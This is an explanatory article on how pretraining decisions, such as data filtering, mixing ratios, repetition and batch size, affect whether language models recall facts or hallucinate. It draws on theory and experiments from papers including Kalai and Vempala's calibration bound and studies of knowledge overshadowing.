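# Pretraining choices and factual reliability in language models

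## What is pretraining, and how could it affect what a model makes up?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in stages, and pretraining is the first and by far the largest. The developer runs a very large body of text, the corpus, through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the model predicts the text well. Most of the facts a model can later give without a search engine enter its weights during pretraining, which is also part of the reason it makes false statements. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which excludes refusals and missing answers. Its example is a widely used chatbot that gave three different dates for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's researchers, all wrong.

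### Predicting the next token

Before training, a program known as a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four or five. From all the tokens so far, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that really follows. Over a text of T tokens, the penalty, or loss, is

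loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each true next token. Suppose a page reads "Edda Morvik was born in Tromsø" (Morvik is an invented botanist), and treat "Tromsø" as one token. A model that gives it a probability of 1% pays a penalty of 4.6 at that point; a model that gives it 50% pays 0.7. The training program works out which small change in each weight would lower the loss, takes a step in that direction and moves on to the next batch of text. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

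The formula does not measure whether a statement is true. As OpenAI points out, the corpus does not label its statements as true or false; it only provides examples of fluent language. If the page had wrongly given Bergen as the birthplace, the same procedure would have raised the probability of Bergen. Even an error-free corpus leads to some false output, for statistical reasons.

### From raw text to assistant

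Few developers disclose how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions for its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a second of 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and a short third stage on long documents. For the larger model, with 32 billion weights, these three stages took about 47 days and the rest of training took about nine.

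The second stage is called annealing or mid-training. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), developers lower the learning rate so that the weights settle. At the same time, they shift the mixture away from general web text towards curated or synthetic material, because another trillion tokens of noisy web pages would by then add little. The length of this stage varies widely. SmolLM2, a small open model, used 1 trillion of its 11 trillion training tokens for annealing, while MiniCPM, another small model, used 20 billion after a first stage of 1 trillion. The survey also suggests that this stage moves a model from memorisation towards abstraction, but only as a possible theory, with no experiment on individual facts to support it.

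Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. If a user types "In what city was Edda Morvik born?", a base model may well continue with a city. It may also continue with a second quiz question, since such sentences occur in quizzes. Researchers testing base models therefore often put a few solved questions before the real one. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, continues with preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a program or another model scores them.

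### One fact on its way into the weights

Developers first decide which sources to collect. The Olmo 3 pool held over 9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedias, and its copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023. Suppose one page on a small museum's website states Morvik's birthplace. If the crawler missed that page and Wikipedia gained its Morvik article in April 2023, the pool may not contain the fact.

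If the page is in the pool, filters determine whether it stays and how often it appears. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web text into 24 topics, ranked the pages within each topic by an automatic quality score, and used the score to set how many copies of each page to include. In their example curve, the worst 40% of pages are removed and the best 5% appear seven times. An exposure is one occasion in training on which the model processes a text that states the fact, so the museum page could provide as few as zero exposures or as many as seven. The score rates the page as a whole, so a well-written page with the wrong birthplace would probably score as high as one with the correct birthplace. Removing duplicates reduces the number of exposures. If a dozen sites had copied the museum's text, perhaps one copy would remain.

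The developer also chooses the mixing ratio, which is the share of training tokens drawn from each source or topic. The Olmo team trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixtures. It then fitted a regression to predict test results from the mixture and chose the mixture with the best prediction. For web text, the chosen mixture had a much larger share of science and software than the web itself does. The team got different mixtures when it tuned for question answering, mathematics or coding instead. A page about an obscure botanist can therefore gain or lose weight in training because of how the mixture affects results on unrelated tests, such as coding.

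Developers can also choose how a fact is worded. The museum states the birthplace in one sentence, in one order, and a developer can leave that wording as it is or have another language model restate it. About 14% of the tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture were synthetic questions and answers, including 3 billion tokens that the team derived from Wikipedia. A developer can also use metadata conditioning, which places a label before the document, such as the site's domain name, its date or a quality mark, so that the model has a chance to learn which kinds of source tend to agree with one another.

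The fact only then enters the weights, and it does so gradually. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this process step by step for invented facts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* Each time a batch contained the relevant passage, the probability of the right words rose sharply within a few dozen training steps, then fell as the model trained on other text. Whether the model answers "Tromsø" depends on how many of these increases add up before they fade, how the user phrases the question, and whether post-training has made the model more likely to answer or to decline.

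### Stored, retrieved or invented

A wrong answer about Morvik can have more than one cause. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions of encoded and known facts. A fact counts as encoded, or stored, if the model reproduces it in a context like the one it learned it from. To test this, the researchers supply the original Wikipedia text up to the missing name, and the model passes if it fills in the name correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts. Success on a variant that ends the same text with a question also counts. A fact counts as known only if the model passes four separate questions without that context, two of which ask about the fact in reverse. In the paper's example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and a model may name the club when asked about Oasis but fail to name Oasis when asked about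 the club.

A slightly weaker term, "extractable", is more useful for most experiments. A fact is extractable if the model has encoded it and can also give it in answer to a differently worded question. Models often encode facts that can't be extracted this way, so failing to answer a question is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact. The test for encoding also measures only behaviour, so a fact that fails it might still be in the weights.

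A model can make up an answer when it hasn't stored the fact. If nothing in the weights links Morvik to Tromsø, the model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a Norwegian-sounding name makes Oslo and Bergen likely after "was born in". It will then write a fluent sentence naming a city, unless "I don't know" has become more probable than any city. More exposures to a fact may get it stored, and more varied wording may make it extractable, but neither helps with a person the corpus never mentions. Guessing also makes storage harder to measure. Some people with Norwegian names were born in Oslo, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model stored the fact.

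### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gets 40 right, gets 50 wrong and declines 10. Model B gets 45 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 35. A table that lists only accuracy would show B five points ahead of A, but not that B makes 30 fewer false statements, mostly because it declines more often. Model C never declines, and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. It has the highest accuracy of the three but makes as many false statements as A.

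The hallucination rate also depends on which questions are counted. Out of all questions, A's rate is 50% and B's is 20%. Out of the questions each model attempted, the rates are 56% and 31%.

Three tests recur in this research, and each handles declined answers differently:

- PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), is a set of about 14,000 template questions about entities of widely varying popularity ("In what city was … born?" is one of the templates), and its score is plain accuracy.
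- SimpleQA, from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, is a set of 4,326 short questions with a single indisputable answer, which a grader marks correct, incorrect or not attempted.
- FActScore, from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, is the percentage of the separate small claims in a longer generated text, usually a biography, that a reference source such as Wikipedia supports.

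PopQA gives both a wrong city and a refusal a score of zero, so its scores cannot distinguish Model A's habits from Model B's. FActScore leaves out refusals and counts only the claims a model makes, so a model that writes three safe sentences can score higher than one that writes twenty informative ones. SimpleQA counts correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and OpenAI used it to compare two real models, where the one with the higher accuracy also had the higher error rate.

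| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, out of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 40 | 50 | 10 | 56% |
| Model B (invented) | 45 | 20 | 35 | 31% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many false answers. Both models went through post-training, so the gap between them alone is not evidence about their pretraining.

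Whether an answer counts as wrong or declined depends partly on the grading rules. Under the original rules of Wei and colleagues, an answer that gives two names, one of them right, is incorrect. Under the revised rules in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), an answer that hedges between several candidates without committing to one counts as not attempted. The same answer can therefore raise the hallucination rate under the original rules but not under the revised ones.

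### What an experiment can prove

Researchers use three kinds of experiment to test whether a pretraining choice changes any of this. The cleanest is to train a small model from scratch on invented facts. The researcher writes biographies of thousands of invented people, decides how often and in how many wordings each birthplace appears, trains a model on that text and then questions it. The model can't have learned the answers from any other source, and the researcher can calculate how often a blind guess would succeed. If two training runs differ only in the number of wordings, and one model answers better by more than the usual variation between runs, the number of wordings caused the difference. But a corpus of uniform biographies looks little like the web, and an effect that is large in a small model may shrink or vanish in one trained on trillions of tokens.

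Injecting facts into a resumed pretraining run gives researchers less control but a more realistic setting. Chang and colleagues took versions of OLMo, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They resumed training on the original data but replaced part of some batches with passages about fictional entities. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and some ten times in paraphrase, at intervals of 100 steps. The team then tracked the probability the model assigned to the right words on 1,800 fill-in-the-blank probes. This shows how an exposure affects a model during real pretraining, but only over a short stretch of training. A higher probability for the right words also doesn't establish that the model will answer a question correctly, much less that it will decline when it has no answer.

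Developers run a coarser version of the same experiment on whole datasets. To judge a candidate source, Ettinger and colleagues continued training on 5 billion tokens of it plus 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. This comparison isolates the effect of the source and takes little enough compute to repeat for dozens of sources, but it does not show which facts in the source made the difference.

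Researchers can also compare finished models. This is the only option for most commercial systems, because outsiders can't retrain them or inspect their data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* tested ten models on PopQA and found that, for almost every type of question, accuracy rose with the popularity of the person or thing in the question. On the 4,000 least popular ones, three models of very different size all scored between 15% and 19%. These results are consistent with the idea that models get rare facts wrong because the training text states them too seldom, but they don't prove it. The paper measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which only approximate how often the training text mentions something, and the models differed in data, size and training method.

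## Why does a model trained on true text still state falsehoods?

Researchers have offered two explanations for why a model makes things up even when every sentence in its corpus is true. The first is that many facts appear too rarely for the model to learn to tell them from similar falsehoods. The second is interference, in which common facts crowd out rarer ones that resemble them.

### Facts that no rule can supply

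Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a model makes false statements of a certain kind. They assumed much more favorable conditions than the real web offers. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact of that kind, the documents are drawn independently from an unchanging source, and the model writes without a prompt. The hallucination rate is the share of the statements the model writes under these conditions that are false.

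The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Morvik's birthplace is close to arbitrary too. Other facts are systematic. For example, a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523 without having seen that pair. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on systematic facts.

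The proof needs two further assumptions. The first is that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones. The second, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity, is that, given the training data, all statements that don't appear in it are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in the source. Under regularity, the model has no grounds for preferring one unseen statement to another.

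### Estimating what the corpus lacks

Any corpus leaves out some facts. One measure of this gap is how often the next document from the same source would contain a fact missing from the training data. Nobody can observe this rate directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of statements in the data.

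If one document is removed from the corpus at random, its fact is missing from the rest only if the corpus stated it exactly once. The share of documents whose fact appears only once therefore estimates how often a new document will state a fact that the corpus lacks. The estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of documents.

Kalai and Vempala call the share of statements whose fact appears only once the monofact rate. If a corpus has 1,000 statements about birthplaces, of which 200 concern people mentioned once and 800 repeat the birthplaces of 100 better-known people, the monofact rate is 200/1,000, or 0.20. Two-thirds of the people appear only once, but the rate is lower because the divisor counts every statement, including repeats. A larger corpus doesn't necessarily lower the rate, because in many natural collections the fraction of items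 that appear once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

### Calibration in bins

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to whole statements. They sort all possible statements into bins by the probability the model gives them, so that each bin accounts for about the same share of the model's output. Within each bin, they spread the source's real probability evenly over the statements and compare the result with the model's probabilities. Miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences and ranges from 0 to 1.

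This is a weak requirement. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability meets it perfectly and is useless.

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If the statements a model rates as likely appear in the corpus more often than its probabilities imply, scaling up those probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss should therefore have little of this error. OpenAI makes this argument, citing GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and became less so after reinforcement learning. However, a multiple-choice test is a much narrower check than the theorem requires, and Kalai and Vempala concede that calibration over free text is infeasible to compute for many models.

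### The bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number of the reader's choosing, the theorem gives

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

where r is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones and n is the number of training documents. Take a monofact rate of 0.20 and a miscalibration of 0.05. With 100 million documents, a million false statements for every true one, and 99% confidence, the last two terms add up to about 0.001. At least about 0.15 of what the model writes about such facts is then false.

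The bound follows from the model's calibration. About 20% of new statements from the source would be facts that the corpus lacks. A calibrated model matches that rate, so it must give unseen statements a total probability of about 20%. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model can't pick out the few true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

No general lower bound on the hallucination rate of calibrated models could be much higher than the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a crude model that writes a random unseen statement with probability equal to the monofact rate and otherwise repeats a random fact from its training data. This model is almost calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the monofact rate.

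The bound applies separately to each type of fact, and for some types it predicts very few falsehoods. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes. But a book or article is usually listed in several indexes, CVs and web pages, so the theorem gives no reason for models to invent references, although they are known to do so. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

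### From writing statements to judging them

In the 2025 paper from OpenAI, Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, derived the result from a more general one. They compare writing valid statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the source and half are random errors. Any language model can take it: an item counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then

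error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − miscalibration

The factor of 2 comes from adding the rates of two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. The model accepts an error when it gives that error a probability above 1/E, so it must write errors at least as often as it accepts them on the test. When the model rejects valid statements, calibration still requires it to place about as much probability below the threshold as the source does. The valid statements below the threshold can hold at most V/E of that probability, because each gets no more than 1/E, and the rest falls on errors. Each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test items, so the two rates add up to twice the misclassification rate.

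The 2025 version covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, which the 2023 theorem left out. For arbitrary facts it gives nearly the same bound, but replaces the monofact rate with the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer other than "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 2023 bound is weak for birthdays because each person has only 364 wrong dates. At 99% confidence, its ratio term would be 0.82, which would cancel the whole result. The corresponding term in the 2025 version is 2/364, or about 0.005.

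The generalisation also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. Older trigram models predicted each word from the two before it, so their prediction after "completely out of" could not depend on whether the sentence began with "she" or "he". If "her mind" and "his mind" are the only choices and the two openings are equally common, such a model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

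### Does this make hallucination inevitable?

Several papers and press articles have claimed that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI gives a counterexample: a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of its training text because it declines to answer far more often than people do in writing. Kalai and Vempala had also cautioned against reading their 2023 theorem, which covers only free writing, as proof of inevitability. OpenAI's 2025 result does allow for declining, but a calibrated model declines only about as often as writers do in its training text, so a model that declines often enough to escape the bound on errors is no longer calibrated.

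Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, object that how often a model states falsehoods depends on its innovation rate rather than its calibration. The innovation rate is the total probability the model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same assumptions about sparse and equally plausible facts, nearly all of that probability falls on falsehoods, whether or not the model is calibrated. Suppose the corpus lacks 20% of what the source would say next, but a model gives unseen statements 40% of its probability. The model is then miscalibrated by about 0.20, so Kalai and Vempala's bound drops to zero, yet about 40% of its output is false. Abandoning calibration therefore reduces falsehoods only if the model shifts probability away from unseen statements.

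Das and Srivastava also close a gap in the original proof. If one assumes only that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and not that they have the same expected frequency, the error term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows with the size of the corpus. For a large enough corpus, the bound then guarantees nothing, which might suggest that more data could eliminate hallucination. The new proof removes this dependence on corpus size, but its bound divides the missing share by roughly the number of facts in the world, so it is close to zero when there are millions of facts. The bound based on the innovation rate doesn't have this weakness.

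These proofs all assume that a model can't do better than chance on unseen statements. That is too pessimistic for real text, where a name like Morvik's is a clue to a birthplace. Kalai and Vempala admit that their assumptions may fail for facts with a mild pattern, and that documents containing several facts might lower the minimum hallucination rate. In their own experiment, Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. This is a limited check, because the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether its content was true.

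### When common facts crowd out rare ones

Models also get wrong some facts that the corpus states many times. Too few exposures is a poor explanation for these errors, which may occur because a related fact appears far more often. Suppose that for every page saying the Norwegian botanist Morvik was born in Tromsø, 100 pages say some other Norwegian botanist was born in Oslo. Predicting "Oslo" after "the Norwegian botanist … was born in" lowers the loss on those 100 pages, whichever botanist they name. The model can learn which city usually follows that phrase and give little weight to the name.

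Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. To measure it under controlled conditions, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on fewer than 20 million tokens of synthetic text. They built pairs of statements from randomly drawn tokens, with most of the wording shared within each pair. The more frequent statement contains a distinguishing string *a* and ends in *A*, while the rarer one contains *b* and ends in *B*. After training, they gave each model the context with *b* and divided the probability of the wrong ending, *A*, by the probability of *A* in the context with *a*. A ratio of 1 means that the distinguishing string has no effect on the probability of *A*.

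The ratio rose in a straight line with the logarithm of three quantities:

- Relative popularity is the number of common statements for each rare one, which ranged from 2 to 100.
- Relative length is the length of the whole context divided by the length of the distinguishing part, and it ranged from 1 to 100. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the word "singer" is one token of seven, so the value is 7. A model in the paper's example answered "Kim Jong Un".
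- Model size ranged from 160 million to 13 billion weights.

Harm grows with the logarithm of the popularity ratio, so raising the ratio from 2 to 10 does as much harm as raising it from 10 to 50. Larger models also show more overshadowing, which is more surprising because they usually know more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress text more efficiently and so merge rare statements into common patterns. But the ratio doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates across all questions. A larger model trained on web text could show more overshadowing on such pairs and still make fewer false statements overall, because it stores more facts. Random tokens also have no meaning that could help a model keep two statements apart.

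The pattern carried over to more natural text. When the team fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary English, the curves from the synthetic experiments predicted the ratios with an average relative error of 8%. Another test suggests that some of the overshadowed information was still in the weights. For each candidate next word, the researchers subtracted the log-probability the model gave it when they hid the neglected part of the question. This raised one model's accuracy on a set of overshadowed statements from 21.6% to 49.5% without further training.

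Recent commercial models make similar mistakes. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. In one example, a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity must be Enrico Fermi rather than Albert Einstein, but a model may still answer Einstein. Over 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts, so ignorance can't explain them all. It is less certain that frequency in pretraining caused them, because the researchers didn't vary the training data and assumed in their mathematical model that the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the two candidates.

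### What a developer could change

The two explanations suggest three changes: fewer facts seen only once, less imbalance between related facts, or a deliberate departure from calibration.

In the theorem, one-off facts indicate that other facts are missing from the corpus. If a developer duplicates each of the 200 one-off statements in the birthplace corpus, the monofact rate drops to zero, but the same facts are still missing. The Good–Turing estimate no longer holds, because the copies aren't independent draws from the source. Adding new documents about obscure people would reduce the number of missing facts. Copying may still help in another way, since Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced hallucination by repeating a small part of the training data to make models deliberately overconfident.

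Lowering the monofact rate can also worsen the imbalance. Suppose the developer instead doubles the 800 statements about well-known people. The monofact rate falls from 0.20 to 0.11, and a model that writes freely would probably make fewer false statements, if only because it writes about famous people more often. But the popularity ratio also doubles, so overshadowing predicts worse answers to questions about Morvik.

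A model that departs from calibration to avoid falsehoods has to assign less probability to unseen statements, and it can move that probability to "I don't know." After pretraining, scoring rules that reward guessing make that answer less likely. A model that never went beyond its training statements would also lose the correct inferences that no document in the corpus states.

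## How often must a model see a fact before it can recall it?

Adding documents about obscure people reduces hallucination only if the model learns the facts in them. One exposure is rarely enough, and the number needed depends heavily on how far apart the exposures are.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

*When Not to Trust Language Models* used Wikipedia page views to judge how common a fact was. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted training documents instead. They processed 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora with a program that recognises people, places and things. For each question in two quiz datasets, they counted the documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?"

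Models answered questions more accurately when more documents in the corpus mentioned both the subject and the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Larger models were also more accurate. On questions with over 100,000 such documents, this model was more than four times as accurate as a version with 560 million weights.

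These counts overstate the number of exposures, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Ten documents may therefore amount to three or four exposures.

Questions about rare facts might also be harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who answered the questions with the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest facts. The rare-fact questions are therefore unlikely to be confusing, but rare and common facts could still differ in some other way. To test for this, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web corpus and chose 100 questions from each frequency band. They then deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a chosen question, about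 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest.

Accuracy fell sharply on the chosen questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus, so those documents were a cause of the correct answers. Accuracy barely changed on questions with few relevant documents, because the first model had already done badly on them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about common facts, but it can't show how much the first few exposures to a rare fact improve recall.

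Collecting more text of the same kind may not help much with rare facts. Document counts in the five corpora had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in the others. Making models larger helps, but slowly. On questions with fewer than 100 documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would take a model with a quadrillion weights according to the paper's introduction, or a quintillion according to its analysis. Both are thousands of times larger than the largest model tested.

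### Model size and topic frequency in one formula

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in a single equation. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automated service checked the 8,913 returned references against bibliographic databases. Each reference received a quality score from 0 to 1 that combined the accuracy of its details with its relevance to the topic. The researchers used the number of works on a topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, as a proxy for how often the training data covers that topic. The number ranged from 32 works on preventing school dropout in rural areas to 8.6 million on energy.

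For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. For a model with 70 billion weights, the formula gives a quality of about 0.58 on climate change and 0.15 on rural school dropout. The coefficients also imply that ten times as many works on a topic improves quality about as much as doubling the number of weights.

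At the bottom of the curve, models mostly produced templated references. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book with different publication years. Models rarely gave fewer references than the prompt asked for, supplying 8,913 of 9,120. When they couldn't recall a real work, they usually made one up or got a real one's details wrong.

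Larger models could recall less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, against 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. This is some evidence that frequency affects recall within a topic, since other texts probably repeat the details of a highly cited paper more often.

Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality among the 16 models, and topic frequency explains a further 18%. Training accounts for some of the remaining 40%, since two models with 8 billion weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, scored 0.32 and 0.05. The frequency measure is indirect because Smith and colleagues had no access to the training corpora. A topic with many works has more papers to remember as well as more text about each one. Matthew Smith co-founded the checking service, but his co-authors compared it with human ratings separately. The service matched those ratings 94.4%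 of the time and never passed a fabricated reference as real.

### What happens after one exposure

Chang and colleagues injected passages about fictional entities into OLMo's training. Their experiment offers a mechanism for why models fail to retain rare facts, which comparisons of finished models don't explain. Some of their fill-in-the-blank probes repeat a sentence from the passage, some reword it, and some require the model to combine several sentences. For each exposure, they measured how far the log-probability of the right ending rose from just before the exposure to its peak in the next 50 steps.

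The gain from an exposure was largest for repeated sentences and smallest for combined ones, and it was larger in a model with 7 billion weights than in one with 1 billion. Surprisingly, it didn't grow as pretraining went on. A model that had processed 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from an exposure than one that had processed 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that larger corpora help because they repeat more facts often enough for the model to recall them, not because the model learns faster.

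After the last injection, the team trained for another 1,500 steps on ordinary text and tracked how much of the total gain remained. It faded quickly at first and then ever more slowly, losing about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The researchers call this a power law. The line they fitted amounts to

share of the gain left after t tokens ≈ a · log₁₀(τ / t)

where *a* measures the speed of forgetting and τ is the number of tokens after which nothing is left.

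### The learnability threshold

If a fact returns within τ tokens, the new gain adds to what remains of the old one, and the probability of the right answer climbs. When the gap is longer than τ, the model loses the whole gain before the fact returns, so it makes no lasting progress however long training continues. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval at which a model can still learn a fact.

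For the 7-billion-weight model at 500 billion tokens, with paraphrased passages and reworded probes, *a* was 0.23 and τ was about 87 billion tokens, or roughly 21,000 training steps. Suppose this model gives "Tromsø" a 1% probability as Morvik's birthplace, and each exposure adds 0.3 (an invented figure) to the log-probability, multiplying the probability by 1.35. Suppose also that exposures are evenly spaced and their gains add up, each fading along the same curve.

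| Interval between exposures | Exposures in 1.5 trillion tokens | Gain left at the next exposure | Probability of "Tromsø" just after an exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 15 | 0% | 1.3% |
| 8.7 billion tokens | 172 | 23% | 1.7% |
| 0.87 billion tokens | 1,720 | 46% | 25% |

In the first row, each gain disappears before the model sees the museum's fact again. In the second, what is left from the previous nine exposures adds about 0.8 of a fresh gain to the newest one, for a total of 1.8. In the last row, all 99 earlier exposures still contribute, and together they add almost ten fresh gains. A larger gain per exposure would raise all the probabilities, but the probability in the first row would still fall back to 1% each time.

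Facts recur at uneven intervals in real corpora because developers shuffle the documents. A fact that usually recurs too late for the model to retain it will therefore sometimes appear twice in quick succession. If that happens near the end of training, the finished model may recall the fact, even though it would have forgotten it with a little more training.

The estimate of 87 billion tokens is also very uncertain. The team observed forgetting over about 6 billion tokens and extrapolated from there. The same calculation gives about 275 billion tokens for the model saved early in training and 295 billion for the late one. Chang and colleagues caution that the true threshold may differ from these estimates, and that it probably depends on the fact, for example how many similar facts the corpus contains.

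### What changes the threshold

Larger models seem to tolerate longer gaps between appearances of a fact. At about 500 billion tokens of pretraining, the model with 1 billion weights had an estimated threshold of 22 billion tokens on reworded probes, a quarter of the larger model's. If these estimates are roughly right, the larger model could gradually learn a fact that appears every 50 billion tokens, but the smaller one could not.

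Batch size, the amount of text the model processes in each training step, had an even larger effect. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 text sequences to 128, the threshold for the larger model fell from 87 billion tokens to about 2.5 billion. Much of this drop occurs because a model with the smaller batch takes 16 times as many steps to get through the same text. Measured in steps, the threshold fell only from about 21,000 to 9,000. Each exposure also produced a larger gain with the smaller batch, but that gain faded sooner, which is why the researchers recommend large batches. However, they tried only two sizes and didn't test different learning rates for each.

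A lower learning rate slows forgetting. For example, the version of the model saved at 1.5 trillion tokens forgot the same passages more slowly than earlier versions did. The difference disappeared when all the versions trained at the same constant learning rate.

Repeating a passage word for word produced larger immediate gains than paraphrasing it, even on reworded probes. But those gains tended to fade faster, and 1,000 steps after the last injections the two methods had reached a similar level. Chang and colleagues use this to explain why removing duplicates improves models, but the difference in forgetting is small. On reworded probes at 500 billion tokens, the decay constant *a* was 0.25 for identical copies and 0.23 for paraphrases, and by 1.5 trillion tokens it was 0.21 for both. Paraphrasing had a clearer effect on the kind of knowledge the model gained. After training on paraphrases,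 the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on exact ones.

### A delay before any facts are learned

The OLMo experiments started from models that had already processed at least 168 billion tokens. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed small models from the start of training. They trained a model with 44 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens, on biographies of invented people. Each biography stated six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer, in randomly chosen wordings. They then tested the model on each person's facts in wordings it had not seen for that person.

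The model first learned only how common each answer was overall, so it could guess a person's birthplace no better than someone who knew only how often each city occurred. It stayed at that level for a long time before it began to connect people with their own facts. This plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so this suggests that the model needs a roughly fixed number of exposures per person before it starts learning about anyone.

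During the plateau, the model was still developing its attention, the part of the network that brings information from earlier tokens to the point of prediction. To predict a birthplace, the model has to use the person's name rather than only the words "was born in". Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new model with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. A similar delay may also occur in larger models. Chang and colleagues found that their smaller model learned erratically at the earliest stage they tested, which suggests that a model may need some pretraining before it learns facts steadily.

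The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the model learned to use names sooner and could then apply this to everyone. But the model took longer to learn about the people who appeared rarely. With a short run or a very large number of people, the plateau took up more of the training time, so a more uneven distribution left the model with more knowledge at the end. Training on a small group of people first and on everyone afterwards worked even better.

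This complicates the overshadowing argument that common facts crowd out rare ones. Some imbalance early in training may help a model learn rare facts later. But Zucchet and colleagues tested this only on synthetic biographies, and a web corpus already contains text about many famous people.

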